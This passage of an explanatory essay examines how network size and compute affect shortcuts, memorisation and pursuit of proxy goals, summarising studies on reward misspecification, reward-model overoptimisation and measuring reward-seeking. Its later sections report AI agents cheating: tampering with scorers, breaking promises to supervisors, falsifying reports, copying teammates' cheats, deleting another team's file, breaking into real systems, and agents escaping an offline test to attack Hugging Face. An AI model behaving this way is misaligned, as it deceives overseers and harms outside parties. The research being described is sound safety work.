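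relative distance = ½ · [1 + (d(h, G) − d(h, M)) / d(G, M)],

where d measures how much two sets of predictions differ. After the same amount of training, networks with few training tasks were close to 1 and did badly on new tasks, while networks with many were close to 0. At intermediate levels of diversity, the networks first came close to the generalising predictor and later drifted to the memorising one, losing their ability to handle new tasks.

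The memorising predictor nearly always does better on the training data, so it is puzzling that the networks learned the general counting rule at all. Wurgaft and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards simple solutions. With 4,096 urns and eight ball types, the memorising predictor must store 28,672 proportions, seven for each urn, while the counting rule stays the same however many urns there are.

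Their formula weighs the two considerations against each other:

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK^β.

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss (its prediction error) is than the other predictor's on the training data. ΔK^β is the memorising predictor's complexity raised to the power β, minus the other predictor's complexity raised to the same power. The exponent α accounts for networks learning less from each additional example. The formula gives the memorising predictor a share of σ(η) in the network's predictions, where σ converts any number into a share between 0 and 1. When η is zero, the two predictors have equal shares.

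In an invented example, a simple strategy has a loss of 0.6 and a complexity of 10, while a complex strategy has a loss of 0.5 and a complexity of 30. With γ = 1 and α = ½, N examples count as √N, so each strategy's total penalty is √N times its loss, plus its complexity.

| Training examples | Simple strategy | Complex strategy | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 60 + 10 = 70 | 50 + 30 = 80 | Simple |
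| 40,000 | 120 + 10 = 130 | 100 + 30 = 130 | Equal |
| 90,000 | 180 + 10 = 190 | 150 + 30 = 180 | Complex |

The switch from the simple strategy to the complex one comes at 40,000 examples, because the penalty for complexity applies only once while the difference in loss adds up with each example. If counting is the simple strategy and storing urns is the complex one, the network learns the general rule first and loses it later, even though the training data hasn't changed.

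Setting η to zero gives the general formula for the switch:

N* = [ΔK^β / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

More training tasks make the memorising predictor more complex. If the complexity gap in the example doubles from 20 to 40, the switch moves from 40,000 examples to 160,000. If storing the tasks also becomes half as useful, because storing so many improves little on counting, the switch moves to 640,000. In the urn experiments, the time to the switch did rise faster than the number of urns.

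The formula fits the networks well. The researchers fitted three numbers (α, β and γ) to 80 per cent of the conditions in each set-up and predicted the rest. Across 72 set-ups, the mean R² for regression was 0.97, and results for the other tasks were similar. They estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing its code together with any data it has to store. This did not work in three versions of the classification task, where they had to multiply the code size of the generalising predictor by five. The networks had memorised small sets of items more readily than the formula predicted, probably because storing a few items is simpler for a transformer than learning to copy a label. So the general rule isn't always the simpler one, even in these experiments.

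Researchers disagree about whether enough diversity permanently prevents a network from abandoning the general rule. In earlier work on the regression task, Raventós and colleagues found a threshold of diversity above which their networks kept getting closer to the generalising predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues confirm this but show that such networks also get closer to the memorising predictor, and at some levels of diversity they approach it faster. They expect many of these networks to switch to memorising eventually. This is an extrapolation, because the required training could be extremely long, and by their own formula it approaches infinity as the two predictors' losses converge.

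### Wider networks memorise more

Wurgaft and colleagues also varied the width of the networks' internal layers, from 32 to 512 units. Given the same tasks and length of training, wider networks memorised at levels of diversity where narrower ones still generalised. This is direct evidence that spare capacity can tie a learner to its training tasks.

In their formula, wider networks have a smaller β and so a smaller penalty for complexity. If a wider network halved the complexity gap in the example above, it would switch after 10,000 examples instead of 40,000. But the researchers fitted β to the networks' behaviour, so it describes the extra memorising without explaining it. Wider networks may also just learn faster, which would make the switch earlier too.

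In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random data, which has no rule to find, and estimated that they could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could hold about 450 megabytes. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for a different family of transformers, so the figure depends on the network and its training. In both studies, storage capacity rose roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

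As Morris and colleagues increased the amount of text, their models memorised until their capacity was full and then began to generalise. The urn networks that generalised first and memorised later were trained for longer on the same tasks, not given more data. When Wurgaft and colleagues added tasks, their networks also moved from memorising to generalising.

### Birds, backgrounds and hair colour

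Memorising can also make a learner more likely to rely on a shortcut, because it can memorise the examples that the shortcut gets wrong. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found this in image classifiers in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appeared in front of water. The other was to tell blond hair from other hair, and few of the blond people were men. The researchers gave the rare groups extra weight in training, so that they counted as much as the common ones, and recorded each classifier's error on the group where it did worst.

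In classifying hair colour, the smallest network had an error rate of 25.6 per cent on the group it classified worst. The largest networks had worst-group error rates above 60 per cent, although they made fewer errors on average and none on the training pictures. In classifying birds, the best small classifier had a worst-group error rate of 26.6 per cent, while the classifiers large enough to fit every training picture had rates of at least 42.4 per cent. The small classifiers could not memorise the pictures of waterbirds on land, so the extra weight given to those pictures in training forced them to rely on the bird, whereas the large ones could rely on the background and memorise the exceptions.

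Sagawa and colleagues propose that large networks tend to learn whichever solution requires the least memorising. In their artificial data, a misleading cue matched the right answer in 2,700 of 3,000 examples, and the true cue was very noisy. By a rough calculation, a rule based on the true cue would get 16 per cent of the examples wrong, so the network would have to memorise about 480 of them. A rule based on the misleading cue would leave only 300 to memorise. If the misleading cue matched the answer in just half of the examples, it would leave 1,500, and the true cue would require far less memorising. In the experiments with balanced groups, larger networks did do better on the worst group.

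The researchers could therefore reverse the effect of size by discarding pictures from the common groups until all the groups were equally large, which left 3.4 per cent of the hair-colour data. A large network trained on this remainder had a worst-group error of 15.1 per cent, compared with 25.6 per cent for the small network, and its average error was about the same.

These results are good evidence that greater size can make a shortcut worse, but only when training gives extra weight to rare groups. Without that weight, classifiers of every size did badly on the worst group. The cue worked on nearly all of the training pictures, so training put little pressure on networks of any size to stop using it. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this, proving that relying on such a cue can improve performance on data from the same source.

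### Shortcuts in larger language models

Recent studies of language models mostly find that size makes little consistent difference. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three sizes of the language model OLMo-2 on 21,606 examples of facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a person's occupation or the country a place is in, had its own sentence pattern. They then asked the models for the same facts using the pattern of a different kind of fact.

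| Parameters | Correct, usual pattern | Correct, another kind's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% |

All three models depended on the pattern, and the largest model's performance fell the most when it changed. When the researchers kept the pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, the models still gave the usual answer about 90 per cent of the time. Accuracy on sentences that expressed the same fact in new words rose with model size, from 53 to 84 per cent, but this gain largely disappeared when the wording came from another kind of fact.

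Size may have mattered so little because even the smallest model probably had far more capacity than the 21,606 further examples needed. The 13-billion-parameter model can store roughly 47 billion bits, at 3.6 bits per parameter. Its original training used 3 trillion tokens, or 64 for every bit, so it could not have memorised most of that text. The same capacity amounts to more than 2 million bits for each further example, although much of it was already in use. A model can therefore be short of capacity in one stage of training and have plenty in the next.

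*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared a much wider range of sizes. It tested three versions of the open model Tülu 3, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which had all been trained to act as assistants on the same set of examples. Accidental regularities in those examples had taught the models, for instance, to give short answers in Malay and Indonesian. The researchers measured this by asking the same questions in English and Malay and comparing the lengths of the answers, and they used similar tests for two other regularities. The smallest model was the most consistently affected, which gives some support to the view that limited capacity makes learners rely more on shortcuts. But all three models had clearly learned the regularities, and the effect did not decline steadily with size.

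The same problem appears in commercial models from late 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 trials, but never answered no to "2+5=7?". In an automated search for such failures, Haiku wrongly contradicted users in 52 per cent of the final test prompts, compared with 9 per cent for the more capable Claude Opus 4.5. But Opus was slightly more likely than Haiku to write unnecessary code. Because the search looked for failures, these figures don't show how often users encounter them. The two models may differ in training as well as size.

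Murray and colleagues traced some of Tülu's behaviours to particular training data. The model often ended its solutions to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that followed 93 per cent of such problems in its training examples. When they removed the phrase, a model trained on the edited examples never used it.

Models that also process images have similar weaknesses. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of them on 124 misleading regularities in pictures and found that even the best models of the time often relied on these. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) examined reward models, which score answers in place of human judges. Versions with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters all did badly on the hardest unfamiliar data, although the larger ones were more accurate overall. Changing the training to discourage judgements based on only one type of input, such as the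 text without the picture, raised average accuracy on unfamiliar data by 6.4, 6.8 and 10.4 points, from the smallest model to the largest. As in the experiment with balanced groups of pictures, extra capacity helped more once the training made the shortcut less useful.

### Which rule is simpler

A bias towards simple solutions helped the urn networks to generalise, but in image classifiers the same bias favours the background over the shape of a bird. The earlier table covers both cases. If the simple strategy is a shortcut and the complex one is the general rule, the learner switches from the shortcut to the general rule at 40,000 examples.

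Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, combine the two cases in one account. They treat learning as compression, in which the learner looks for the rule with the lowest total of

L(p) + N · (average excess cost per example).

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe rule p. The excess is the number of extra bits needed to record each right answer because p predicts imperfectly. Each example has full weight here.

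In the test, a network has to decide whether a handwritten digit is above or below 5. The digit's colour is a crude clue, its shape is a reliable one, and a small watermark shows which source the picture came from. To use the watermarks, the network has to memorise many arbitrary patterns, which don't help with pictures from a new source. Suppose the colour rule takes 10 bits to describe and has an excess loss of 0.5 bits per example, the shape rule takes 60 bits and has an excess loss of 0.1, and a rule that uses all three clues takes 460 bits and has none.

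| Training examples | Colour | Shape | Everything, including watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 65 | 460 |
| 1,000 | 510 | 160 | 460 |
| 10,000 | 5,010 | 1,060 | 460 |

With these invented numbers, the learner picks the colour rule up to 125 examples, the shape rule from there to 4,000, and the watermark rule beyond that. Only the shape rule works elsewhere. A learner with too few examples takes the crude shortcut, and one with very many can learn the peculiarities of its sources. Marty and colleagues report that real networks moved through the solutions in the order their theory predicts. They varied the amount of data and not the size of the network, so their results concern a shortage of examples.

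More varied training changes the costs. Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, argue that a shortcut becomes more expensive as environments multiply, because the learner needs a correction for each environment in which it fails. They call this an "exception tax". A general rule costs more at first but needs no corrections. If L₀ is the cost of the shortcut, L_inv the cost of the general rule and c the cost of each correction, the general rule becomes cheaper after about

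E* = (L_inv − L₀) / c

environments. With a shortcut of 100 bits, a general rule of 1,000 and corrections of 30 bits each, that happens after 30 environments. If the corrections resemble each other, the learner can store them more compactly and the change comes later.

Dittrich and Kinne infer that limited capacity favours regularities that hold in every environment, while ample capacity lets a learner keep its shortcut and patch it where it fails. Their argument is theoretical, and they did not test it on trained networks. They also warn that a regularity can hold in every environment for the wrong reason. If the same faulty camera takes all the pictures, a rule that depends on the fault will look general.

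Their argument also holds only above a minimum budget, because a smaller one can't fit the general rule. With the same bit counts and 50 environments, the shortcut and all its corrections take 1,600 bits.

| Capacity | What the learner can store |
|---|---|
| 500 bits | The shortcut with 13 corrections |
| 1,200 bits | The general rule, or the shortcut with 36 corrections |
| 2,000 bits | The general rule, or the shortcut with all 50 corrections |

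At 500 bits, the learner can learn only the shortcut, and more capacity would help it. At 1,200 bits, the general rule is the only way to do well in all 50 environments. At 2,000 bits, the learner can do equally well in training with the general rule or a patched shortcut, but the patched shortcut will fail in a fifty-first environment. Capacity no longer forces the learner to use the general rule, though a strong bias towards short descriptions would still lead it there. The bird classifiers followed this pattern. Sagawa and colleagues varied their size from 1 to 10,000 random features and found the lowest worst-group error at 90.

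Both sides are therefore right in some cases. Limited capacity favours shortcuts when the general rule is more complex and the learner can barely represent it, but favours general rules when the alternative is a long list of cases or exceptions. Neither effect necessarily appears if the shortcut never fails in training, as with running to the right in the original CoinRun levels.

### Predictions and goals

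These experiments concern predictions, not goals. As in the work of Binz and colleagues, the researchers fixed what counted as success, and capacity affected only how the networks achieved it.

An agent that memorises would probably behave differently from one that relies on a shortcut. An agent that had memorised a separate series of moves for each training level would fail in a new level, but this would be a loss of competence, not goal misgeneralisation. The finding that wider networks memorise more therefore doesn't imply that larger agents acquire more proxy goals. The studies of shortcuts are more relevant, because an agent can follow a simple cue competently in places it has never seen. However, none of these studies measured what a system would do to obtain that cue.

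## What more compute does to the pursuit of proxies

As an agent gains compute, it usually gets better at obtaining whatever it pursues, including proxies. This does no harm while pursuing the proxy also advances the intended goal, as it often does early in training, when almost any gain in skill helps with both. It becomes harmful when the agent is skilled enough to get more of the proxy by giving up some of the intended goal.

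### Larger networks with faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked for that point in four simulated environments. They wrote nine faulty reward functions, each a plausible stand-in for what a designer would want. They trained agents on these functions and also scored every agent on the true reward. Within each environment, the largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

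| Environment | Fault in the reward | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes, suddenly |
| Pandemic policy | Gives health too little weight | No |
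| Pandemic policy | Ignores political cost | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid (an Atari game) | Gives smooth flying too little weight | No |
| Riverraid | Rewards survival without shooting, not points | No |
| Insulin treatment | Counts medical risk instead of cost | Yes, gradually |

The clearest case is the reward for average speed. Small networks let the cars they controlled merge onto a highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and kept them there. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 20 travel at 28 metres per second. If it never merges, the other 19 travel at 30, and the average for all 20 is 28.5. Stopping the car therefore earns more reward, even though it never reaches its destination.

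All of these agents trained on the same reward, so the small networks had no better goal than the large ones. The small networks did less damage because they didn't find the exploit. Their limits made a bad proxy safer to pursue, whereas Sorg's birds needed a proxy in the first place because they were limited.

Other resources had similar effects. In Riverraid, longer training on the reward that ignored smooth flying first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had not lowered it. In the traffic simulation, finer control over a car's acceleration also lowered the true reward.

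In most cases, the faulty and true rewards had a clear positive correlation, even in agents that exploited the difference between them. The correlation was weaker after training than near the start, so a designer who checked it early would have overestimated how closely the faulty reward tracked the true one.

In four of the nine cases, making the network larger did no harm. For example, larger networks rewarded for surviving without shooting flew more skilfully, passed more checkpoints and scored more points. The pandemic result also depends on what counts as the true reward. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. It scored worse only because Pan and colleagues counted the political damage from acting before the public could see the danger. They chose the faults in the rewards themselves, so five cases out of nine doesn't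 estimate how often real rewards fail this way.

The sudden changes are harder to dismiss, because tests on slightly smaller networks would have given little warning of them. Pan and colleagues tried to detect harmful policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each of their detectors performed close to chance in at least one of the five cases they tested.

### Optimising past the peak

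Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found a formula for this kind of rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Companies often optimise language models against a reward model trained on human judgements. The reward model is a proxy, and collecting enough human judgements to find all its errors would be very expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of the humans. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimised language models against the small ones, and measured how the large one's score changed.

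One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n answers, and the developer keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. A larger n takes more compute and moves the chosen answers further from what the model would normally write. Gao and colleagues measured this distance as

d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n),

which is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The gain in true score over a single answer closely followed

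R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α sets how fast the true score rises at first and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down. The slope of this curve is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at

d* = α / (2β), where the gain is R* = α² / (4β).

Beyond this peak, more sampling makes the answers worse, and at d = α/β the whole gain has gone. With invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the formula gives these results:

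| Answers sampled | Distance d | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.30 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The proxy's own score rises in every row of the table, so a developer who watched only that score would miss the peak. For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve was R(d) = d(α − β ln d), which has different constants and peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

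Extra compute helped when it went into the reward model. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which makes the true score peak higher and at a greater distance. If β in the example fell from 0.2 to 0.1, the best gain would double to 1.6 and would come at d = 4, where the weaker reward model's gain has fallen back to zero. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at about the same distance and it did not exploit the proxy's errors more.

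That last finding conflicts with the traffic results, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of language model. A likely explanation is that the smallest traffic networks could not carry out the exploit, while both language models could write answers that the reward model scored incorrectly. Size may matter mostly when it lets a model carry out an exploit that smaller models cannot.

### Better knowledge and a wrong goal

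Ngo and colleagues consider an agent whose slightly wrong goal stays fixed while its knowledge improves. Suppose a customer-service agent values good ratings for their own sake. Solving a customer's problem gets a good rating 80 per cent of the time, and flattery gets one 90 per cent of the time. If the agent wrongly believes that flattery works only half the time, it will solve the problem. Once it learns the true rate, it will flatter the customer instead.

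The most damaging thing for an agent to understand may be its own training. Ngo and colleagues note that an agent which understands how people evaluate it can exploit their mistakes selectively, where they are unlikely to notice. They also expect some agents to become fixated on the feedback mechanism, because it accompanies reward in every task, whereas a coin or a yellow gem belongs to one environment. An agent needs a fairly good model of the world to represent the feedback mechanism, so the small networks in the maze experiments could not have learned this proxy.

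### Measuring reward-seeking

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI models for this fixation. They call the process that scores a model's output its grader, and define reward-seeking as how much the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that earns high reward from habit, without representing a grader, is not a reward-seeker. In one of their examples, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

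Prompts like this make poor tests, because capable models may recognise them. When the researchers set a grader's preference against a user's in a prompt, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and followed the user. The researchers therefore changed what models believed through further training, in four steps:

1. Pick a neutral feature of computer code, such as building a list with a compact expression (a comprehension) instead of a loop.
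2. Write thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals in which the grader prefers comprehensions and another authority prefers loops. Write a second set with the two preferences swapped.
3. Train one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they use comprehensions.

The measure of reward-seeking is

gap = rate(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − rate(G prefers not-f, D prefers f),

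where f is the feature, G is the grader, D is the other authority and each rate is how often f appears. If one copy uses comprehensions in 70 per cent of its answers and the other in 30 per cent, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with the other authority would have a negative gap.

The second authority is necessary because, in early trials, models taught about one authority at a time inferred that everyone else shared its preference. A model that learned only that graders like comprehensions might use them because it assumed that users like them too. Giving the two authorities conflicting preferences rules out that explanation.

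The researchers also calculated the gap in log-odds, replacing each rate p with ln(p/(1 − p)), because a rate near 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move.

### Growth over a training run

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run trained for capabilities and included no safety training. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, which served as a control. Covering six pairs of authorities, three features of code and two directions required training 36 copies of each checkpoint.

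Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's lead over every other authority grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The gaps between users, leadership and the law changed much less, so the models were not simply becoming more obedient to every authority. The grader's lead grew strongly on short Python problems, but the growth was smaller and less certain on longer programming exercises.

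The researchers then replaced code style with honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and it could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents described either a grader that rewarded completing tasks and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
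|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by 68 at the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

### Checks on the method

Nobody knows what o3 pursues, so the researchers tested the method on models whose tendencies they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader instead. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model had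 already favoured the grader, but the method still failed the check on those tasks.

They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit their rewards. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b to 86 in Redwood's version. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned to exploit rewards less thoroughly. Redwood had not trained either model to prefer a code style, so the effect of the training extended well beyond cheating.

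### Narrow tricks and reasoning about reward

A model can exploit its reward without being a reward-seeker. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a post by Højmark and colleagues about their research, gives the example of a model that always marks difficult software tests as ones to skip. The model may do this from habit, without considering who scores the result. A reward-seeker works out what its grader rewards, so it may never cheat if the grader rewards good work.

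An agent that has learned a habit of skipping tests should fail differently in a new environment from one that seeks reward. The habit has no effect where there are no tests to skip, but a reward-seeker can find new ways to score well with a new grader, so it can pursue the proxy competently in environments it has never seen.

Models seem to differ in how readily they extend learned cheating to other problems. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes experiments with about 750 coding problems and 26 ways to cheat. After training on examples of cheating, OpenAI's gpt-oss models generalized the cheating to other problems much more readily than Alibaba's Qwen 3 models did. EleutherAI had also found it harder than expected to produce cheating through reinforcement learning.

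More varied training, which corrected the CoinRun agent's behaviour, may do little against reward-seeking. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents gave up a proxy once pursuing it lowered their reward in enough training levels. When the proxy is the grader's approval, no level can have this effect, because that approval determines the reward. Training can penalise a reward-seeker only for misjudging what the grader will approve, which teaches it to predict approval more accurately.

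### Objections to the measurement

A later checkpoint might follow the grader more often because it learned the invented documents better, or because it reasons for longer and has more chances to recall them. Højmark and colleagues examined several such explanations and found none sufficient. The gaps for the other authorities stayed flat, which also counts against these explanations, since better recall should have widened those gaps too. But in some tasks the models rarely recalled the documents, so the size of the gap depends partly on how often they did.

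The invented preferences were also strange. A model could reasonably follow the grader instead because OpenAI's leadership seems unlikely to have a strict policy on quotation marks, or because such a policy would hardly matter. This objection doesn't apply to the test with promises, where the late checkpoint sometimes acknowledged in its reasoning that it was about to deceive its supervisor.

The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so they don't show how the released model behaves. Safety training might make a model put its developer's wishes first, but it might also teach the model what safety graders reward. The 33-point gap in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had prepared for release, suggests that safety training does not reliably remove the tendency.

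The method measures only behaviour, so it cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other goal. Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Fable 5 and found representations connected with grading. Suppressing them lowered the model's reward in training, but the effects on behaviour were mostly superficial, such as fewer of the stylistic habits that graders encourage. There was no serious increase in bad behaviour. The representations were also less active in ordinary use than in training. Awareness of a grader can therefore influence a model without determining all of its behaviour.

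The study's main weakness as evidence about compute is that it followed one training run. Reward-seeking increased with more reinforcement learning, but the model's knowledge and skill also changed during the run, and the study did not vary the number of parameters.

### The newest models cheat less

Cheating by AI agents was common in mid-2026. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). If reward-seeking grows with training, later models should cheat more.

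In December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in AI safety testing. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method and gives further rates. Each agent faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to finish a task. One agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

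| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so its rank among models with similar estimates is uncertain. But chance cannot explain the difference between 1 and 50 per cent.

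More capable models do not always cheat more. In these figures, Opus 5.5 cheated less than Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheated less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. These comparisons don't show that compute caused the improvement, because developers also change rewards, safety training and tests between versions. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as Astra, which suggests that the developer's methods mattered more than the resources behind a particular model.

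Rates of reward hacking also depend heavily on the tasks. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 earlier models on tasks with tempting shortcuts and found rates from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for a DeepSeek model. The two sets of figures therefore don't show that Anthropic's models have become worse since Sonnet 4.5.

### Low rates of cheating and good goals

The o3 experiment shows why a low rate of broken promises can mislead. When the models believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 9 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the early one. A developer who ran only that test would conclude that training had made the model more honest. The other half of the experiment showed that the late checkpoint's honesty depended far more than the early one's on what it believed the grader rewarded.

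A model could therefore have a low rate on Gray Swan's tests because it cares about doing the task properly or because it expects graders to punish cheating. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so models cannot have memorised the answers, but a model can still recognise an unfamiliar scenario as a test. The rates are good evidence that the newest models have fewer crude tricks, but weaker evidence about their goals. Running Højmark and colleagues' test on GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 would help distinguish between the two explanations.

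Low cheating rates can also rise when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and the rate was 94 per cent among those that saw an accepted cheat. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem with no examples to copy, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen an empty record.

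Reward-seeking explains part of this, since an accepted cheat is evidence of what the grader rewards. But most agents also copied a cheat labeled as rejected. An agent that cared only about approval would have avoided it, so imitation must play a part. Whichever cause matters more, the rate at which agents cheat when working alone is a poor guide to how often they will cheat in a team.

Models that cheat do not necessarily misunderstand what people want. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that models which exploited METR's scoring code disavowed such strategies when asked. The models also showed awareness that users would object, so a better understanding of users' wishes would not have stopped them.

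### When the simulation was real

In several incidents in 2026, agents' surroundings changed without anyone intending it. Anthropic examined four of them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). During cybersecurity tests, its Claude models broke into real outside systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

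The models may have wrongly believed that everything in the exercise was simulated, in which case breaking in would harm nobody and would be what the testers asked for. The lack of concealment is only weak evidence for this, since a model that didn't care about the harm would also have had little reason to hide the break-in.

But how much evidence an agent needs before it stops also reflects its values. Suppose that finishing the task is worth B, that breaking into a real system does harm H, and that the agent thinks the system is real with probability p. It should continue only if

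B > p × H.

If the benefit of continuing (B) is 1 and the harm if the situation is real (H) is 1,000, the agent should stop once the probability that it is real (p) exceeds 0.1 per cent. An agent with good values could still continue if it were certain enough of being in a simulation to put p below that. An agent that puts p at 5 per cent and continues is treating the harm as less than 20. Both agents carry out the same break-in, so an observer can't tell from the behaviour alone which one undervalues the harm.

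A third reading is that the agent learned something closer to a heuristic for acting. If every earlier exercise had been a simulation, checking whether a system was real would have taken time and never increased reward. Training would favour agents that ignored signs that a system was real, and this heuristic would fail the first time those signs were accurate. Such an agent might care about real harm and still act without considering it.

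These readings lead to different predictions about the effect of more compute. A better model of the world should correct a false belief, and more time to think gives an agent a chance to question a habit, but neither makes an agent care more about harm. Giving similar models conclusive proof that a system is real would help distinguish the readings. If they then stopped, the fault was mainly in their beliefs or habits. The models in the incidents had some evidence that the systems were real and discounted it, which suggests at least that they gave too little weight to the possibility of harm.

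A wrong belief is a less convincing explanation for what OpenAI's agents did in July. Faisal describes how about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. Even an agent that thought everything around it was simulated would have known that deceiving the scorer was not the task. This looks much more like pursuit of a score, although we can't tell from the incident alone whether the agents valued the score or had learned tricks for raising it.

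### Which proxies shrink and which grow

The effect of compute depends on what keeps a proxy in place.

| Why the agent pursues the proxy | Effect of more compute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot plan or remember enough to do well otherwise | Shrinks, if training can still change the goal | The bird that seeks variety |
| Training penalises the proxy only rarely | Shrinks, if the compute goes into finding and learning from the rare cases | The corner of the maze |
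| Training never penalises the proxy | No predictable change | Running past the coin |
| The reward has a flaw that takes skill to exploit | Grows | Blocking the slip road |
| The proxy is the grader's approval | Probably grows | The late o3 checkpoint |

The first row follows from Sorg and colleagues' experiments and applies only when something chooses the internal reward again as the agent's limits loosen. The last row has the least evidence, mainly from one training run. The low rates of cheating in the newest models also show that developers can at least suppress the most visible results.

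Hägele and colleagues found that capable models' mistakes are often inconsistent. This is not evidence against the last two rows, because they assumed correct rewards in their tests and did not vary what models believed about a grader.

Only the first row describes something that is fully a heuristic value. Reward-seeking seems too demanding to be one, since an agent has to know a good deal about graders before it can pursue their approval. But it may be efficient across many tasks, because the agent can use the same strategy, working out what the grader rewards, for all of them. Højmark and colleagues expect further training to favour it for this reason. If they are right, training on more varied tasks removes narrow proxies, such as reaching the corner of a maze, but also makes this broader one more worth learning.
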